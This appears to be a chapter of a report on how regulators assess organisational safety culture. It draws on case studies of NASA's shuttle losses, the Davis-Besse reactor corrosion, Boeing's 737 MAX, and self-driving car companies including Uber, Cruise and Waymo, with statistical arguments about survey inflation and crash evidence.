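Little depended on the results of most of these surveys. If a regulator used the scores to decide whether a company could release a product, staff and managers would have a strong reason to raise the scores without improving the culture.

Managers and staff at a nuclear plant could easily inflate its score on a safety culture survey. Everyone at the plant knows the right response to a statement that safety comes before production. Managers can remind staff that jobs depend on the result, or hold the survey just after a popular investment in safety. Nobody has to lie outright, since a worker who is unsure whether to mark 5 or 6 can choose 6.

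Small changes in how staff answer would be enough to change the ranking. In the nuclear survey, if a fifth of the staff at an average site had marked every statement one point higher, the site's score would have risen by 0.2 points, moving it from the middle of the ranking to roughly the top fifth.

Inflation also makes a high score weaker evidence. Suppose half of all the plants that would honestly score in the bottom half inflate their scores enough to reach the top group. A high score would then be only 1.1 times as common among the better plants as among the worse ones, down from 1.4. For the self-driving cars, a high score would be worth about 11 million miles instead of 32 million. If poor performers inflated their scores more often than good ones, a high score could become worthless as evidence or even count against a company.

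Norway's petroleum regulations have included a requirement on safety culture since 2001, and *Social construction HSE culture* (2011) notes that people saw excellent safety as part of the industry's "licence-to-operate". The Norwegian National Rail Administration's authorisation also depended on improving its culture. It put a lot of effort into measures after the 2010 assessment, but Rolfsen argues that these suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to fix. The administration could show that it had taken action more easily than it could show that people had begun to work differently.

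Researchers can reduce the incentive to fake survey answers by keeping them from anyone who could reward or punish people for them. Hjellvik and Sætrevik (2020), in *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, sent a survey to about 450 employees of a Norwegian shipping company and matched the answers to later safety records. The researchers saw the completed forms but knew each ship only by a code. The company knew which ship each code referred to but never saw the forms. This protects crews from their employer, but a regulator could not use it to license a particular ship, because licensing would require knowing which ship the answers came from.

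An assessor can also compare the survey with evidence that is harder for the company to manipulate, such as maintenance backlogs, unannounced visits and interviews with former staff, although records can also be faked or left incomplete. Bad survey scores are less likely to have been manipulated, because a company that wants permission to operate has no reason to make its culture look worse than it is, though staff in a pay dispute might exaggerate their complaints.

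## How safety cultures decay and whether regulators notice

A survey or audit describes an organisation at the time it is carried out. A regulator who approves a system based on its developer's safety culture also has to assume that the culture will last, and that somebody outside will notice if it doesn't. NASA, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and Boeing all had formal safety reviews and outside overseers. At all three, people knew about a problem for months or years and carried on until something failed.

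### Challenger

Two large boosters helped launch the space shuttle. Each was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night in Florida, a joint on one of Challenger's boosters leaked. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA knew that hot gas sometimes eroded the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints. The design did not allow for any erosion, but when engineers first found some, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying. Engineers then treated similar damage as normal, and when flights with slightly worse damage ended safely, they came to accept that damage as normal too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

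A safety culture can decay without anyone making a reckless decision. Suppose reviewers accept any damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before. After ten such decisions, they could be accepting about six times the original damage.

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She later explained in *System Effects* why the warnings alarmed so few people. Undamaged flights often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Once damage became common, its regularity made the joint look predictable. The worst damage happened in such unusual conditions that engineers did not expect it to happen again.

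In January 1985, a space shuttle stood on the launch pad through three nights of record cold, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). After it returned, engineers found that gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to recur. In the month before the Challenger disaster, NASA marked the joint problem as closed in its tracking system.

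On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay until the temperature was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but NASA's managers now expected them to prove that it was unsafe. They couldn't, because the earlier judgement that the joint was safe had made the necessary tests seem unimportant. Thiokol's managers then met privately, voted without the engineers and withdrew the objection.

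### Columbia

After a presidential commission investigated the disaster, NASA promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle and to put safety ahead of the schedule. It reviewed its whole list of critical parts, began tracking trends in faults, and let engineers take part in every level of pre-flight review. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, but the office had no direct authority over safety staff at NASA's centres, who relied on funding from the programmes they were checking.

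Other improvements gradually disappeared. Budget cuts in the 1990s reduced the safety staff again, and NASA handed more of their work to contractors. The new International Space Station added deadlines. The cuts looked harmless because 87 flights in a row ended safely. By the zero-failure rule, that record supports only the claim that NASA would lose no more than about one shuttle per 29 flights on average.

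On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

NASA had treated foam strikes as it had once treated the O-ring problem. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but the shuttle's fragile heat-resistant tiles needed frequent repairs anyway, and staff came to see foam damage as routine maintenance. Foam had come off the same part of the tank as in the accident on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. At that rate, it would have happened on about 11 of the 112 earlier flights, none of which lost a shuttle to foam. Eleven cases without a loss support only the claim that at most about one in four such cases would be fatal.

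In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA gave this incident a lower status than earlier ones, set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch, and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

During the flight, engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the wing. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They then told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, although only the pictures could have shown how bad the damage was.

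A company that has grounded its own fleet at heavy cost would normally seem likely to correct future faults. NASA had similarly stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and other problems it classified as serious. An assessor who looked at those decisions would have seen a good safety culture and missed the failures, which involved problems NASA had classified as minor.

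Outsiders had noticed part of the problem. A safety panel in 1985 and an independent team in 1999 both warned NASA not to treat the shuttle as a routine, operational vehicle. But Vaughan explains that outside reviewers came infrequently and heard about a problem only if engineers had defined it as serious. Senior managers also relied on project teams for their analysis. Everyone at NASA knew about the foam and the O-rings, so nobody had to hide anything. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" because the way the organisation passed information upwards obscured how serious the problems were.

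The board adopted most of Vaughan's theory, but this is not independent support for it. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two disasters, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia warned that NASA's renewed vigilance would "inevitably dissipate over time". NASA hired a consultancy to change its culture within three years and wanted the first data in six months. Only 40% of staff answered the consultants' survey. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss before NASA retired it in 2011, but that is weak evidence that the culture had improved. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

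### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water. The lining had not been designed for this and had bulged slightly. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

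Two reports describe years of warning signs at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant: the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) and *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) by the GAO, which investigates for Congress.

| When | Sign of trouble | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1998 to 1999 | Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 | FirstEnergy and the NRC | FirstEnergy repaired a valve, but leakage stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 |
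| Late 1998 to May 2001 | Boric acid clogged air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning | FirstEnergy and the NRC | FirstEnergy cleaned them 28 times |
| Summer and autumn 1999 | Rust appeared in the filters of radiation monitors | FirstEnergy and the NRC | NRC inspectors called it a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Spring 2000 | Rust-coloured acid covered part of the reactor lid | FirstEnergy and an NRC inspector | FirstEnergy removed some of it and restarted the plant |
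| 2001 | Similar reactors had dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube | The industry and the NRC | The NRC asked for inspections by the end of the year, but let Davis-Besse run until February 2002 |

Even after the valve repair, the plant was losing 130 to 270 gallons a day more than before. This was well within the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so neither FirstEnergy nor the NRC pursued it hard. But tests had shown that a leak too small to measure directly could corrode steel at about four inches a year. At that rate, acid could eat through the lid in 20 months, less than the time between the plant's last two refuelling shutdowns.

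Between 1991 and 2001, FirstEnergy cut the plant's engineering staff from 218 to 123, losing people who might have found the leak, and cut the engineering budget by almost 60% after inflation. Eleven of the 21 engineers responsible for particular systems had less than three years' experience in the job. For about a decade, mainly because of the cost, managers also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

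Internal checks gave false reassurance. In 2000, the plant's quality auditors praised engineers for their "noteworthy persistence" in thoroughly cleaning the lid. The auditors had read a report about the work but had not seen the lid or the video of it. Workers had removed the cleaning equipment after a day to keep to the schedule. The plant's managers told the NRC task force that until they discovered the hole, they had believed their system for correcting problems worked well. Five months after the discovery, *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a presentation by FirstEnergy's nuclear division (FENOC), listed that system among the causes.

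In 1998, a worker complained about having to repair an air cooler without a respirator and perhaps inhaling boric acid dust. Company investigators confirmed there was acid on the cooler but did not find out where it came from. They treated the complaint as a health issue and missed what it revealed about the reactor.

FirstEnergy said that staff had expected cracks to appear at older plants first. The NRC replied that they had behaved as if a leak "can't happen", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

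### How the regulator rated the plant

The NRC rates plants by colour, from green for acceptable performance to red for the greatest safety concern. Davis-Besse received only green ratings from April 2000, when this system began, until the discovery of the hole. The NRC had considered the plant a "good performer" in earlier years too.

The good rating made a mistake harder to correct, because the NRC spent less time on plants that seemed to be doing well. Suppose one plant in ten has a serious hidden defect, and normal inspections find half of such defects. If inspectors find nothing, the chance that a plant has one falls from 10% to about 5%. If a good rating halves the number of inspections and they find only a quarter of the defects, the chance after a clean result is still nearly 8%. A regulator who doesn't account for the reduced inspections will underestimate the risk.

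The new rating system also limited what NRC inspectors could report. They had mentioned leakage, acid and rust in several earlier reports, but from 2000 they could report only issues of more than minor significance, and these signs did not qualify because the leakage was below the limit. Inspectors at the plant did not know what the rust might mean, and the specialists who might have known did not hear about it.

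In *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Industry*, Bonaca and Powers, two of the NRC's safety advisers, thought the rating system was badly suited to detecting a declining culture. Few plants crossed its thresholds, and the industry had used the same performance measures since the 1980s and had learned how to score well on them. Bonaca and Powers suggested watching how managers behave during refuelling shutdowns, when every extra day costs money and there is pressure to skip inspections. Staff at Davis-Besse left acid on the reactor lid during such shutdowns.

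FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on the shutdown and repairs, and the NRC allowed a restart in March 2004. In a company survey a few months earlier, about 17% of workers still believed that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. The NRC continued its extra checks, which included reviewing 20 independent assessments, and was satisfied by 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems. The regulator did hold up the plant over its culture, but only after the discovery of the hole led it to look for problems there.

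### Peer pressure and insurance

American nuclear operators also inspect each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other plants visits each site, watches people work, and gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO's grades matter because other chief executives hear about them. Those executives have a stake in each other's plants, since a bad accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power, and American law makes every operator contribute to the compensation. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A company with a poor culture can therefore lose money and standing before it has an accident.

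INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent a damning letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

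Bonaca and Powers credit organisational improvements with part of the large gains in American plants' performance after Three Mile Island. INPO probably contributed to the gains, but its effect is hard to isolate. Every American plant belongs to INPO, which leaves no comparison group, and the NRC's rules and the plants' equipment changed over the same period. Other countries copied the method without creating a comparison group. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) based its peer reviews, which began in 1991, on INPO's experience, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*.

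Davis-Besse belonged to INPO throughout the years its lid was corroding. The NRC task force found that some outside reviewers had noted the plant's long history of leaks but had not connected the signs. Keeping grades confidential may encourage people to speak frankly to INPO's teams, but it also prevents the public from comparing the grades with later events.

### The NRC's changing approach

In 1998, the NRC's commissioners decided that inspectors would infer how good a plant's managers were from how well the plant ran, rather than assess them directly. After Davis-Besse, GAO recommended looking for early signs of decline, and pointed out that Brazil, Canada, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom already assessed safety culture or reviewed operators' own assessments. The NRC disagreed, and its spokesman told CBS News that assessing a plant's culture was "too subjective to have any real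 effect on safety performance".

The industry had similar objections. At a June 2003 workshop, recorded in the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop*, Charles Dugger of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, argued that objective regulation of culture was impossible and could create a minimum standard that companies would then aim for, whereas the best companies had improved because they wanted to. Thomas Murley, a safety consultant, agreed that nobody could really quantify culture, but thought regulators could watch for early signs of decline, such as overdue maintenance, leaking valves, superficial explanations of odd equipment behaviour, and restarting a plant before fully analysing an incident.

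Davis-Besse had several of these signs. That is weak evidence for the list, because Murley presented it a year after the plant's problems became widely known. Many safe plants may also have had leaking valves and overdue work.

The NRC soon changed its position. In August 2004, its commissioners told staff to include safety culture in the oversight of reactors. An NRC staff paper written after a public meeting in November 2005 proposed relying as far as practical on assessments by the operators and INPO, with NRC staff checking that the results matched their own impressions. Relying on these assessments saves the NRC effort but makes the two overseers less independent. If the NRC and INPO each had a 30% chance of missing a failing plant and judged it independently, both would miss it 9% of the time, compared with 30% if the NRC accepted INPO's view.

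From 2006, inspectors also linked their findings to aspects of culture, and the NRC could require an independent culture assessment at a plant whose performance had fallen far enough. The NRC published its nine safety culture traits in a 2011 policy statement. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) argued that safety suffers when managers ignore or punish workers who raise concerns, as happened at Davis-Besse and Millstone in Connecticut.

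Under this approach, inspectors still have to find faults at a plant before they can judge its culture. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and to remove unnecessary burdens from its oversight of reactors. If the NRC responds by inspecting less or recording fewer minor findings, it will also have less evidence about culture, because that evidence can consist almost entirely of findings that seem minor, as it did at Davis-Besse.

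### Boeing

Boeing had built successful aircraft for decades when it designed the 737 MAX, and the FAA trusted it with much of the certification work. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing's own employees check many parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA could not easily replace them, because few outsiders know a new aircraft as well as the people who built it. But those employees work for a company that wants the aircraft approved quickly.

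The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS used data from only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

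The House Transportation Committee's investigation in 2020 found that some people at Boeing had seen the danger. In 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Years earlier, a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

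In 2016, before the MAX entered service, Boeing ran an internal survey of the people doing the FAA's checks. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured something close to what a regulator needed to know, but the FAA did not see the results until after the crashes.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The feedback had worked in that people identified the cause quickly, but they did not correct it in time.

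Boeing then reorganised its engineers, created a board committee on safety and expanded its safety management system. Congress ordered an expert panel to examine the results. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, held more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Many employees did not understand the new safety system or know which reporting channel to use, and managers could still retaliate against employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

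The review panel had done most of its work before the next accident, so its findings are harder than most to dismiss as hindsight. On 5 January 2024, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the cover in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it in September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets, but they made no record of this, so nobody knew that the bolts needed checking.

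In June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its rules on removing parts. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with those rules. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened the type of panel involved, and that person was on holiday when the others opened one.

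MCAS was a design fault and the missing bolts were a manufacturing fault, so a good fix for one would not necessarily have prevented the other. But in both cases the FAA relied on work it did not check closely. After the blowout, the FAA sent more inspectors to the factory and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. In autumn 2025 it raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA.

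That arrangement lets the FAA compare its inspectors' results with those of Boeing's staff. If the inspectors find more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, Boeing's checks are probably weaker. This is a better test than asking Boeing's staff about their values, though it will reveal little about design mistakes like the one in MCAS.

### Allowing for hindsight

Investigators blamed organisational failings in all of these cases but, as with Snorre Alpha, they already knew the outcome. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA's decisions about foam were mixed in with hundreds of others about problems that turned out to be harmless. Vaughan similarly argues that NASA's reforms after Challenger may have prevented some accidents, but that those successes are invisible, and after Columbia people noticed only the failures.

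As with Texas City, nobody held equally thorough inquiries at similar organisations without accidents. Many American power companies cut costs in the 1990s, so the cuts at Davis-Besse may have been typical. If plants with intact reactor lids made equally deep cuts, such cuts would be a poor warning sign, even if they contributed to the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

By the end of November 2001, inspections had found cracked tubes in the lids of all the other American reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, when the NRC asked other plants about corrosion, the results were much better than at Davis-Besse. The shared design therefore explains the cracks but not the hole in Davis-Besse's lid, which makes an organisational explanation more plausible. Chance may also have contributed, since some cracks leak more than others. The NRC task force made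 only limited inquiries at three other sites and did not compare their budgets, staff turnover or unresolved leaks with those at Davis-Besse.

A fairer study would take a set of organisations that had serious events and match each with several similar ones that had none. Researchers would collect records from all of them up to the day before the event, including budgets, overdue repairs, staff complaints and earlier inspections. They would remove anything that revealed the outcome, then ask experienced assessors to judge each organisation's safety culture.

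Suppose the assessors rated the culture poor at 80% of the organisations that later had a serious event and at 40% of the others. A poor rating would then double the odds of a serious event. If one organisation in a hundred has a serious event over the period, an organisation with a poor rating would have a risk of about 2%. That would justify extra inspections, but most organisations with poor ratings would still have no serious event.

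To reliably detect a difference even as large as 80% against 40%, researchers would need more than twenty organisations in each group. There have not been that many reactor meltdowns, so they would have to include serious defects found before they caused an accident, like the one at Davis-Besse. Or they could assess every plant now, seal the results and compare them with what happens over the next ten years. That would take longer, but the assessors could not be influenced by knowing which plants later had accidents.

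## Automated vehicles, from early trust to later data

Regulators had to decide which self-driving car companies to trust before anyone could know how often the cars would kill people. Robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver, have since driven hundreds of millions of miles. That is enough to check some of those early decisions, even though nobody made sealed predictions at the time.

### Uber in Tempe

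On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB found in 2019 that the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone.

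The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but seldom checked the recordings.

An assessor could have discovered most of this before the crash by asking for the safety plan and the records of camera checks, but Arizona didn't require anyone to ask for them. The evidence about culture was also much stronger than the evidence from mileage. Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles, and at the human death rate, the chance of a death in that distance is only about 3%. If Herzberg had survived, the mileage would have provided almost no evidence about the risk of death.

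### Safety cases that evidence can disprove

UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles written largely by Koopman and first published in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case. The safety case has to cover the company's safety culture as well as the vehicle's sensors, software and maintenance. It also has to explain how engineers learn of problems on the road and then correct the vehicle or the safety case. An independent assessor checks it. The standard sets no pass mark for culture and no maximum crash rate.

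UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measured values with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a value crosses its threshold, the claim is false or at least no longer justified.

Suppose a developer claims that its cars fail to wait for a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet meets 2,000 such buses a week. At that rate, the fleet would average about one failure every five weeks. The developer sets a threshold of three failures in a week, which chance alone would produce only about once in 17 years. If the cars really fail once in 500 encounters, they will average four failures a week, with a 76% chance of reaching the threshold in any one week and a 94% chance of doing so within two.

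The developer would learn that the claim was wrong without waiting for a car to hit a child, but only if somebody counted the failures. The software may not record an error when it wrongly drives past a school bus, so the developer also needs reports from bus drivers or recordings that people review.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe the twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, applies to each new version of its driving system. They give four as examples of process criteria. The other labels below follow from the paper's descriptions.

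| Criterion | What reviewers examine | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target | Process |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Both |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its check | Process |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts started by other road users, compared with a reference driver | Performance |
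| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers | Performance |
| Impeded progress | Bad stops, slowing and stranded cars | Performance |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Performance |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Performance |
| High severity | Behaviour in situations likely to cause serious injuries | Performance |
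| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with known bugs, assuming the worst plausible outcome | Both |
| Risk management | Whether teams resolve serious open problems on time | Process |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend them | Process |

Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports the new version's results. A steering committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets in advance and makes the final decision. It can also limit the fleet's mileage, choose the cities and release the software in stages. No single criterion automatically decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases.

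Setting targets before seeing the results makes it harder to relax them for a version that managers badly want to release. But the paper doesn't state the targets, so readers can't judge how strict they are. Everyone involved works for Waymo, including the separate team that writes the safety case and looks for flaws in the process.

The process criteria depend on safety culture, although it is not one of the twelve criteria. A team can close all its serious problems on time by classifying fewer problems as serious, much as NASA did with the foam strikes. Favarò and colleagues themselves warn other companies that the criteria are not sufficient without good safety management.

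### Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main American competitor. In June 2023 it said on its website that "safety never takes a backseat", as Koopman recalls in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*. Cruise also reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software misidentified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

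Cruise's staff met several regulators the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody at the meetings mentioned it. Cruise's staff played a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it at some meetings. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

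Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its January 2024 report, the firm did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its reports to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

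Cruise's failure was different from Uber's. Its engineers identified the dragging within hours, and the company recalled its software the following month. Internal reporting worked, but regulators could not rely on Cruise to tell them what it knew. A survey asking employees whether they felt free to raise concerns might not have revealed this problem.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their number of crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar surface streets.

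| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74 to 94) |
| Injury involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% (63 to 92) |

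The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and totals. The intervals come from the standard formula for rare events and treat the human rate as exactly known. Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these reductions, but a biased comparison could still exaggerate them.

Many drivers don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

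The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). For crashes involving cyclists it was 1.19, but the interval was wide (0.38 to 3.69) because there were only three such crashes.

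The two analyses use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS researchers' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and adds unreported crashes. The IIHS researchers used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's own figure for its cars is 0.67, which is 47% below even the lower benchmark. It is therefore fairly clear that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though how many fewer is disputed.

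Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because nobody inside can get hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. If those 31 crashes had caused injuries as often as the crashes with people on board, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about 74% below the rate for human drivers.

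This check is not fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies. IIHS said in its announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that federal data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The researchers also note that outperforming human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, does not by itself make a car safe.

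### Deaths

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of the 275 million that the zero-failure rule requires. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre y ahora prepara* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million a quarter, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

But the rule applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the fallen rider. Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault, but both count here because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of which driver was at fault.

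With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 578 million miles, which Waymo would meet around the end of 2027 if nobody else died. The present record rules out only death rates above about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Waymo compares better with human drivers when the benchmark is local. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's distance, with a 6% chance of two or fewer. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If Waymo had a third fatal crash, the relevant figure is the chance of three or fewer, which is 15%.

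It is settled that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes in these cities. They probably also kill fewer people, but this is not established, because Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too little data for each. Ordinary injury crashes are frequent enough that, at the current mileage, an update that doubled them would show up within about a month. If an update doubled only the serious ones, from roughly two a year to four, nobody could be sure of the increase for several years. For those crashes, the public has to rely on Waymo's approval process.

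### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle driving around such a bus. Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier incidents.

Waymo's cars often stopped correctly for school buses but left too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes cars driving off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded back its stop sign. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, one month after the investigation began.

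A week later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask about 19 violations documented by the Austin school district (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district said that Waymo refused. Waymo filed a formal recall on 10 December, but more incidents occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January, and the NTSB began its own investigation.

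In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after the update. The rate could have halved and most violations would still have come later, because the period after the update was much longer, Waymo's fleet was driving more, and people were watching for them. But a successful repair should have nearly eliminated the violations. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

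Waymo's crash comparisons count a school-bus violation only if the car hits somebody. Schools in Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 violations. Even if all 25 were harmless, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that at most about one in nine such violations would injure a child. A safety performance indicator for school buses could have exposed the problem earlier. Waymo has a criterion for compliance with traffic law, but either its tests missed this behaviour or its reviewers accepted the risk.

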